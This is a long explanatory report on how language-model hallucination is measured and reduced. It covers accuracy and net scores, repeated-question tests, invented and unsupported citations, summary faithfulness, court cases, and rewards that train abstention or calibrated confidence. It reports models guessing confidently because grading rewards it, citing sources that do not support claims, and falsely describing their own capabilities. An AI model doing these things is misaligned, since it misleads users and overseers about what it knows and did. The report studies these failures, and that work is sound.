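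Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it did not get right, so its total number of wrong answers depends on its accuracy. Settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top three places for net score, so Gemini 4 Carbon scored no more than 64. If it got x% of the questions right, its net score is x − 0.04 × (100 − x), which means x can be no higher than about 65. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore answered between 1% and 4% of all questions wrongly, and its accuracy was at least 13 or 14 percentage points below that of Claude Fable 5.2.

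The choice between the two again depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon gets 65% right and 1.4% wrong, the best case that these figures allow. Per hundred questions, it then gives 14 fewer right answers than the other model and about 10.6 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If it gets only 50% right, and so 2% wrong, that threshold rises to 2.9 times.

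LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, but with only 1.7 billion parameters it stores relatively few facts. If it answered 5% of the questions correctly, an 8% rate would mean that it answered 8% of the remaining 95% wrongly. That is 7.6% of all questions, more than it got right. A small model's low rate mostly reflects how often it declines to answer, and its usefulness depends on whether something else can supply the answer.

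### What version 1.1 changed

Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 in October 2026, removing questions that models now answer correctly too often for the questions to distinguish between them. Most models score lower as a result, even though they did not change.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a model gets 600 right and 100 wrong and declines 300. Its accuracy is 60%, its net score is 50, and its hallucination rate is 25%, because it gave wrong answers to 100 of the 400 questions it didn't get right. Removing 200 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy to 50% (400 of 800) and its net score to 37.5, and raises its share of wrong answers from 10% to 12.5%. The hallucination rate stays at 25% because its formula ignores correct answers.

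Net scores, accuracy and wrong-answer shares from before October 2026 are therefore not directly comparable with later ones. A model's net score may appear to drop several points that autumn only because easy questions were removed. Artificial Analysis charts the old and new net scores together for models tested on both versions, which shows the size of the effect for each model. Hallucination rates should be more comparable, though not perfectly, since a model may have missed some of the removed questions.

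The rise in the best net score from 4.8 to 67 is therefore only an approximate measure of progress. It probably understates the gap between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.2, because the newer models were tested on a version without the easiest questions.

Developers might also train on a published test, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain the answers, so Jackson and colleagues released only 600 of the original 6,000 questions. Models that had trained on the public questions would be expected to do better on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions. There is therefore no sign that training on them inflated the results, although the comparison cannot rule out training on the documents from which the questions came.

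### Asking the same question again

Scores like these come from asking each question once. Jackson and colleagues justify this by repeating the whole test ten times with a sample of models and finding that each model's net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, since a single question changes the 100-point score by more than 0.005. The standard deviation is therefore under half a point on the 100-point score.

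However, a model's overall score can stay stable while its answers to individual questions change between runs. Suppose a model answered 500 of the 6,000 questions by tossing a coin between a right and a wrong answer. The gains and losses would largely cancel, and its net score would vary by less than 0.4 points from run to run. A user who asked one of those 500 questions would still get the wrong answer half the time. Measuring this instability requires repeated runs of the same questions, with the answers compared question by question.

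*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did so for 18 current models. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced the Google test on November 24. It has 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture, sorting a list or following a formatting rule. More than half include an image. Only 12 tasks deal directly with facts, by asking about things that never happened or don't exist, so the exam is a weak measure of how much models remember, but it is useful here because of the repetition.

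The tasks come in 136 families, each with an original task and three variants that have different names, details or layout but the same logic. The team kept only tasks on which at least one of several models from earlier in 2026 had failed. They also gave each original task to four people and kept only those that at least three solved. Every model then attempted every task six times, without tools.

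The team calculated the chance that four of the six attempts, picked at random, are all correct. If c of the six are correct, that chance is the number of ways to choose four from c, divided by 15, the number of ways to choose four from six. One wrong answer in six therefore lowers the score from 1 to 5/15, or one third. The strictest measure multiplies this figure across the four tasks in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 picked answers are correct.

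| Model | One attempt correct | At least one of four correct | All four correct | All 16 in the family correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

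Kelly and colleagues emphasize the last column, in which small error rates grow into large ones. The second and third columns better show how much answers vary between runs. If a model either always solved or always failed each task, the two columns would be equal. They differ by 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, by 3.8 points for Claude Fable 5.2, and by 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra.

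GPT-6.2 Astra's few errors are therefore almost all on tasks that it fails every time. If each attempt had an independent 97.8% chance of success, it would succeed 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time. The actual figure, in the last column, is 92.4%, because the failures are concentrated in a small number of tasks. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in that column comes from tasks that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from tasks on which its results varied.

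The better models in this table have less varied results, so a detector that looks for disagreement between repeated answers might miss a larger share of their remaining errors. This inference is uncertain for two reasons. The exam records only whether each answer is correct, so a model that fails a question six times may have given six different wrong answers, which such a detector could still catch. Also, misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers, and these errors may be more stable across attempts than errors in recalling facts such as dates.

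An error in the answer key would also look like a consistent failure. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three tasks together produced only 11. The team had checked that family by hand and found the reference answer correct. Claude Fable 5.2 audited the failures for the team and flagged 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. That share is small, but GPT-6.2 Astra gave only about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts, so a few bad reference answers would noticeably affect its result.

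Wording also made a difference. A model that failed one task was only slightly more likely to fail the others in the same family. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures had them all on a single task. A model can give the same wrong answer to one phrasing every time and still answer a close variant correctly, which is a reason to vary the question when checking an answer.

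Some of the errors resemble the false answers seen in memory tests. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or gave the usual solution to a well-known puzzle whose details the team had changed. People made this kind of mistake too. When one candidate question asked about an event that never took place, three of the four human testers named a real treaty.

When models failed, they usually didn't signal that they might be wrong. An AI judge found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second judge found lower rates but the same order. Nobody checked the correct answers for these signals, so the figures don't show whether answers that express doubt are more likely to be wrong.

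*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers repeated questioning over a longer period, with questions closer to what people ask chatbots. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. They then assessed by hand the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They checked the answers for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, current information, consistency, and balance on civic matters. With so few questions, the results are better evidence of which kinds of error occur than of how often.

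Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. In other errors, models presented old figures or policies as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. A chatbot could repeat an error like that every day for ten weeks, and a user who asked again to check would become more confident in it.

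## Error rates in citations, summaries and conversations

People also ask chatbots for references, summaries and long explanations, and error rates on these tasks have not fallen at the same pace. The best models have almost stopped inventing references, but in early 2026 leading models still often cited real sources for claims those sources did not support.

### Invented references

In 2023 William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references, and GPT-4 had made up 18%.

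Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University checked whether findings like this one still hold in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a paper put online on November 2, 2026 and described in a blog post of the same title (Turner, 2026). They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models, both small open-weight ones and large commercial ones, and compared the results by release date. Most of the findings had stopped holding or become much weaker within 15 months of being published. In the case study on references, the best current models invented none or almost none.

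Queen and Zou classify two related problems, invented software package names and errors in niche subjects, as weakened but not gone. Invented package names are a security risk because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to make up.

A retest of famous findings may overstate overall progress. Once a failure is well known, like miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", developers have a reason to fix it, and descriptions of it may appear in later models' training text. Similar failures that nobody wrote about could persist. But relying on old findings is also misleading. Turner points to an April 2026 study in the journal *PLOS One* that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain kinds of exam question, but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

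### Real sources that do not support the claim

A model can cite a real source for something the source doesn't contain. A reader who only checks that the source exists will miss this error. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests for it in conversations of several turns.

The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. Each question comes with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim. After each of the first two answers, a second model playing the user reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers.

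For law, research and medicine, an automated judge picks out cited claims and searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds. It opens full pages and PDFs instead of relying on search snippets. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is incorrect or the source does not support the claim. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time.

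By this standard, a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, and a false claim without a citation does not count. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge looks in them for packages, functions or arguments that do not exist, and counts the whole answer as a hallucination if it finds even one.

| Model | Research | Medicine | Law | Programming | Average |
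|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 92.8% | 52.8% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1% | 85.9% | 46.0% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 85.6% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.6% | 29.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3% | 74.0% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 52.6% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

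These results are from February 2026, and all the models in the table now have successors. The last column averages per-claim error rates with a per-answer error rate, so it is useful for ranking models but doesn't give the error rate for any particular use.

Web search helped most in research and medicine, where Claude Opus 4.5's error rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 Thinking in law, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming with search. Search nearly eliminates errors on easier tests. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 Thinking with search answers 95% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong.

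For the research questions, the team also reported the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Wrong or invented reference | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search mostly fixed the references, but GPT-5.2 Thinking still made claims that its sources did not support about half the time. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so they had to describe papers they had not read in full. Claude cited more encyclopedias and fewer research papers than GPT, so its lower rate may partly reflect a choice of sources that are easier to read and describe.

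Fan and colleagues found reference failure rates of 28% and 39% without search, whereas Queen and Zou found that the best models invent almost no references. Fan and colleagues' test was harder because it asked for a source for each detailed claim, often on a little-known topic, and counted a real reference with wrong details as a failure. Queen and Zou's newest models were also more recent. A model that can list ten real papers on a popular subject may not be able to recall the right paper for an obscure claim.

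To test the automated judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers by hand. They agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time. The judge's verdict matched their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for an older automated method that reads only search snippets. The judge is therefore accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 75%, but differences of a few points between models mean little. The check covered only one of the four subjects, and the judge ran on GPT-5 mini, which comes from the same company as several of the models it graded.

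In the three subjects with citations, models made more errors in later answers. Fan and colleagues think a model builds on its own earlier mistakes, since it rereads the whole conversation before each answer. They found that only 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came up again later, so direct copying explains only part of the increase. Follow-up questions may also be harder, because they tend to ask for more detail. In programming, the error rate fell from turn to turn, as conversations moved from broad requests such as building a program to narrow ones such as fixing one function.

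Letting a model reason before answering usually lowered the error rate, but more reasoning did not always lower it further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low reasoning, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned longer cited more sources and made more claims, which created more chances for error. The rates do not include this effect because the judge checked at most five claims per answer.

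A smaller experiment by the same team used 350 short questions to test when models decline to answer. The same question templates were used for invented artworks and research papers and for real but obscure ones. Models declined less often and gave more false answers when the items were real. This fits the earlier account of familiar names, in which partial recognition suppresses a model's tendency to decline. It also means that a test using only invented items would underestimate how often a model guesses.

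### Summaries of a document the model has been given

Summaries should be easier, because the model is given the source and does not need to remember or find anything. The longest-running public record comes from Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Vectara's leaderboard has tracked hallucination in summaries since 2023 and covered more than 160 models by 2025. A small classifier called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) scores how consistent each summary is with its source document, which measures faithfulness rather than factuality.

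By 2025 several models had error rates close to 1% on the original test, which used short documents. Vectara found that the leading models' scores had become too close to tell the models apart, so it replaced the test with a harder one. The new test uses about 7,700 longer articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens.

Error rates rose immediately from about 1% because the test documents had changed, so the increase is not a sign that models got worse. AI CERTS's *Generative AI Hallucination Tracker Reaches New Milestone* gives early results of 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and older model. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* lists later results from the same test, including 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

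More surprisingly, small models did better than large ones from the same company. A plausible explanation is that small models stay close to the document's wording, while larger ones draw conclusions and add background, which the classifier marks as unsupported even when it is correct. If so, part of the gap is a difference in style. The ranking also has little to do with how well a model answers questions from memory. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had one of the higher error rates in these summary results but a good net score, 26.2, on AA-Omniscience.

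The classifier's own mistakes also affect the figures, most of all when errors are rare. Suppose a judge catches 70% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 3% of faithful ones. The measured rate is then:

measured rate = 0.70 × true rate + 0.03 × (1 − true rate)

A model with a true error rate of 2% would get a measured rate of 4.3%, and a model with a true rate of 1% would get 3.7%. Most of the flagged summaries would contain no errors, and the better model would look only slightly better. On harder documents, where the true rates might be 10% and 5%, the measured rates with the same judge would be 9.7% and 6.4%. This is one reason to make a test harder once error rates are close to zero.

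*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which has co-authors from Vectara, reports that specialized classifiers like HHEM did poorly against human labels on summaries by ten models. It proposes replacing them with FaithJudge, in which a large language model judges a new summary after seeing several summaries of the same article that people have already labeled. These examples show which details summaries of that article tend to get wrong. FaithJudge agrees with human labels much more often, but people first have to label summaries of every article in the test.

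A large model used as a judge can also favor text that resembles its own. Google DeepMind's first FACTS test, which asks models to answer requests using only a long document, averaged the verdicts of three judge models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce this bias. It also rejected answers that were faithful to the document but did not address the request, so a model could not score well by saying very little.

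In December 2025 Google DeepMind combined a new version of that test with three others to form the FACTS Benchmark Suite. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average accuracy, 68.8%. It scored 84% on questions it could answer using search, 76% on questions from memory, 69% on requests about a document and 46% on questions about images. The document score isn't directly comparable with Vectara's 13.6% error rate for the same model, because FACTS uses more varied requests and requires answers to be useful as well as faithful.

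Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* objects that Google wrote the test and a Google model ranks first on it. Google kept part of the test private, which makes that part harder to train on, and it accepts models from other companies. The tasks Google chose could still happen to suit its own models.

### Conversations that users have flagged

All these tests use questions that researchers or models wrote. OpenAI also tests models on real ChatGPT conversations in which users reported an error, with identifying details removed. It measures whether a new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported.

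OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported errors. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on their predecessors. The gains were largest at the fastest settings, where models reason least. OpenAI reported that an earlier release, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*.

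The way OpenAI selects these conversations makes large measured improvements likely. Suppose an old model answers 1,000 questions. It always gets 50 of them wrong, and it gets another 100 wrong half the time, so it makes about 100 errors in total. Users flag all of them. If OpenAI ran the same model on those 100 conversations again, it would get about 75 wrong, because it would answer about half of the 50 inconsistent ones correctly this time. A new model that is also wrong on 10% of all questions, but on unrelated ones, would get only about 10 of the 100 wrong. Measured errors would fall by 87% even though the two models are equally reliable.

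The real bias is probably smaller, because OpenAI uses conversations with several earlier models, and related models tend to share weaknesses. But the test still favors the newer model whenever the older one produced some of the flagged answers. It also leaves out the most convincing errors, because users flag only the ones they notice. The test does give good evidence of whether a known error has gone away, and a model that repeats a reported error probably makes it consistently.

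For estimates closer to everyday use, OpenAI has run models on prompts chosen to resemble ordinary ChatGPT traffic. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The headline improvement of up to 40% comes from comparing GPT-5.2 Thinking with GPT-5.1 Thinking, which did worse than the model it replaced, GPT-5 Thinking. The share of responses with a major error was about a fifth lower for GPT-5.2 Thinking than for GPT-5 Thinking.

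The hallucination rate that drew the most attention at the launch of GPT-6 Astra came from a different test, an "internal hallucination benchmark". OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same page describes a test of misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, on which Astra was three times less likely to err. That ratio matches 12.2 to 4.2, so the benchmark very probably measures claims of this kind, such as falsely saying it has access to a tool. It is weak evidence of how often the model gets a date or a drug dose wrong.

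OpenAI also changed the published error rates after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to show that Astra's rate fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, and that both were back at their original values by the next day. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and setup, but Astra's whole error rate is only about that large.

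Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, pointed out that OpenAI had not even published the number of test items. A rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error, from chance alone, of about 4 percentage points with 100 items and a little under 2 with 500. Without the number of items, no outsider can tell whether 2% and 4.2% are really different results.

### Why court cases can multiply while error rates fall

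In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, most of it false citations. The database grew from more than 100 entries in May 2025 to more than 500 by that November, while models were getting better at citing real sources.

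There is no contradiction, because the number of cases depends on much more than the model's error rate:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share that nobody checks × share that a court notices and records

Suppose lawyers write 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 5% contain an invented citation, 20% of those go unchecked, and courts record 30% of the unchecked ones. Courts would record 30 cases. If use later grows to 500,000 filings and the error rate falls to 1%, with the other rates unchanged, they would record 300, ten times as many, even though the error rate is a fifth of what it was.

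The other two factors can also change. Lawyers may check less carefully once a tool is usually right, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases. Some lawyers also use free or outdated models that are much worse than the best ones. A rising count is therefore only weak evidence about model quality, though it does show harm to clients and courts.

The database also mainly captures the errors that are easiest to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can establish in minutes that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to find that it does not support the argument. Fan and colleagues found that failures of this second kind were far more common than bad references in every subject with citations, including law. If models stop inventing cases, the number of recorded incidents could fall sharply while lawyers go on citing real cases that do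 not support their arguments.

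## Training models to decline instead of guessing

Models would avoid many false answers if they declined whenever they were likely to be wrong. But most tests reward guessing, and so does the most common way of training models to reason.

### How grading rewards a guess

A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing never scores worse on average. Even a model that guesses someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, some guess always has a higher expected score than declining, whatever information the model has about the question.

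OpenAI reviewed ten influential tests in 2025 and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a model could score lower for declining to answer than for hallucinating.

OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, its o4-mini model got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

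The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a chosen confidence t the break-even point, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

With a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (OpenAI's 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2.) Giving t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer has the same effect. With a penalty of 3, o4-mini would score −201 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −56, so both would score higher by declining every question.

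Some exams for students have used such penalties, including older versions of the American SAT, and they state the rule in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models, because a question alone rarely indicates how much harm a wrong answer would do. They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models and a simple check for hallucinations. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. These are the results when the question did not mention a scoring rule, with the wrong-answer shares worked out from the published scores:

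| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and one third of those for Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy would leave it out. When the question included the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. With no penalty, where the instructions told the model to guess, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of declining.

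Stating the rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 per hundred questions and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Without the check, however, the models declined more often as the penalty rose but not nearly often enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

### How ordinary reinforcement learning encourages guessing

Developers can build the same incentive into training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For reasoning models, the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is right, so declining to answer gets no more reward than answering wrongly.

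In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with a version of the ordinary reward that gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including declining. On four sets of factual questions asked without documents, Llama declined 15% on average before training and none afterward. Its right answers rose from 32% to 37% and its wrong answers from 53% to 63%, or about two more wrong answers for each additional right one.

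*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) examines the same problem by comparing how often four models refused unsolvable questions before and after reinforcement learning. It also describes a reward for both solvable and unsolvable questions. A right answer to a solvable question earns 1, and any other response earns 0. On an unsolvable question, only "I don't know" earns 1.

This reward can teach a model to recognize a question with a missing or contradictory premise. It doesn't remove the incentive to guess on a hard question that clearly has an answer, such as an obscure person's birthday, because "I don't know" still scores 0.

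### A reward with three outcomes

To discourage guessing, Wei and colleagues give the model a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several answers to each training question, and training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose a group of four responses contains one abstention and three wrong answers. Under the ordinary reward, all four score −1, so the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-outcome reward, the abstention scores 0 and the group average is −0.75, so the model becomes more likely to decline. If the group instead contains two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.25, and the model becomes less likely to decline. In general, training favors abstention on a question when the model's wrong answers outnumber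 its right ones, so the threshold is an accuracy of one half on attempted answers, as with the AA-Omniscience net score.

The team trained both models on a single set of questions, called CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three others. These are the averages without documents:

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, right or not | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
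| Llama, three outcomes | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, right or not | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, three outcomes | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Compared with the ordinary reward, which a developer would otherwise have used, the three-outcome reward led Llama to give 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. For Qwen, the reductions were 10.0 and 57.7. That is a good trade for almost any use in which errors matter, but Qwen now declines more than two thirds of the questions. When the models had retrieved documents to read, Llama gave 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones.

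Changing the reward for an abstention moves the threshold. If it earns a points, answering pays only when p is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama on CRAG, with documents:

| Points for an abstention | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

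Per hundred questions, raising the threshold from 25% to 50% loses about 1 right answer and removes 7.5 wrong ones. Raising it again to 75% loses 6 more right answers and removes fewer than 4 wrong ones. Declining to give the answers least likely to be right therefore prevents many errors with little loss, but further caution removes more right answers than wrong ones.

The best reward for an abstention, like the best penalty, depends on how the model will be used. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but they score models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which also gives abstentions 0. If each abstention is instead worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores higher, with 51.6 points per hundred questions against 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

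### A reward for accurate confidence

A model trained this way has one threshold built in. If it states how confident it is instead, each user or program can choose where to draw the line. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives:

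reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At a confidence of 0.1, a wrong answer scores −0.01.

If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating its real chance of being right and, because p² rises with p, by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

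Not every confidence reward has this second property. A reward for calibration alone would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. Adding a point for correctness does not always fix this. If the penalty is logarithmic instead of squared, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. The squared (Brier) penalty avoids the problem because it never exceeds 1.

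Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A calibration error of 0.37 means confidence and accuracy differ by 37 percentage points on average.

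| Training | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Right, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. On unfamiliar tests, ordinary training made calibration worse than in the base model, whereas the Brier reward roughly halved the error. The remaining gap, 21 points on average, is large. A user who relied on this model's stated confidence outside its training subject would often misjudge which answers to trust.

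A model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, for example by always reporting 50% confidence when it is right half the time. The ordinarily trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. The Brier-trained model reached 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere, which is useful but far from reliable. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

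This method does not reduce coverage until someone applies a threshold, but it makes responses longer from the start, because the model discusses its uncertainty before giving a confidence score. The average HotpotQA response grew from 92 tokens to 249. Leaving out the discussion cut that to 113 and raised the calibration error to 0.09, still far below the ordinary model's.

### Predicting success before answering

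A model could also predict whether it can answer a question before trying, and decline the ones it would probably get wrong. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six open-weight models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to choose between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. They had each model attempt every problem five times. A math problem counted as solvable for a model if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

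The simplest method, fine-tuning the models to output the correct decision, left them with an average of only 33.7% of their original performance in math and 19.9% in science. A model that has lost most of its skill also needs to delegate far more problems than its training labels indicate. Reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a decision that matched the label and −1 for one that didn't, preserved about 100% of performance in both subjects and usually led to better decisions.

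Supervised training did less harm when the examples included a written rationale, but the decisions were still poor. A model can decline about as often as it should and still decline the wrong questions. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the math problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. Attempting every problem would have been right 81.8% of the time. The version trained with reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

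### Long answers

All of these methods depend on judging one short answer. A biography or a medical explanation contains many claims, so a factuality reward has to combine the judgments of all of them. It can count a response as wrong if it contains any falsehood. OpenAI's 2025 paper does this in its theory but notes that degrees of error would be more natural.

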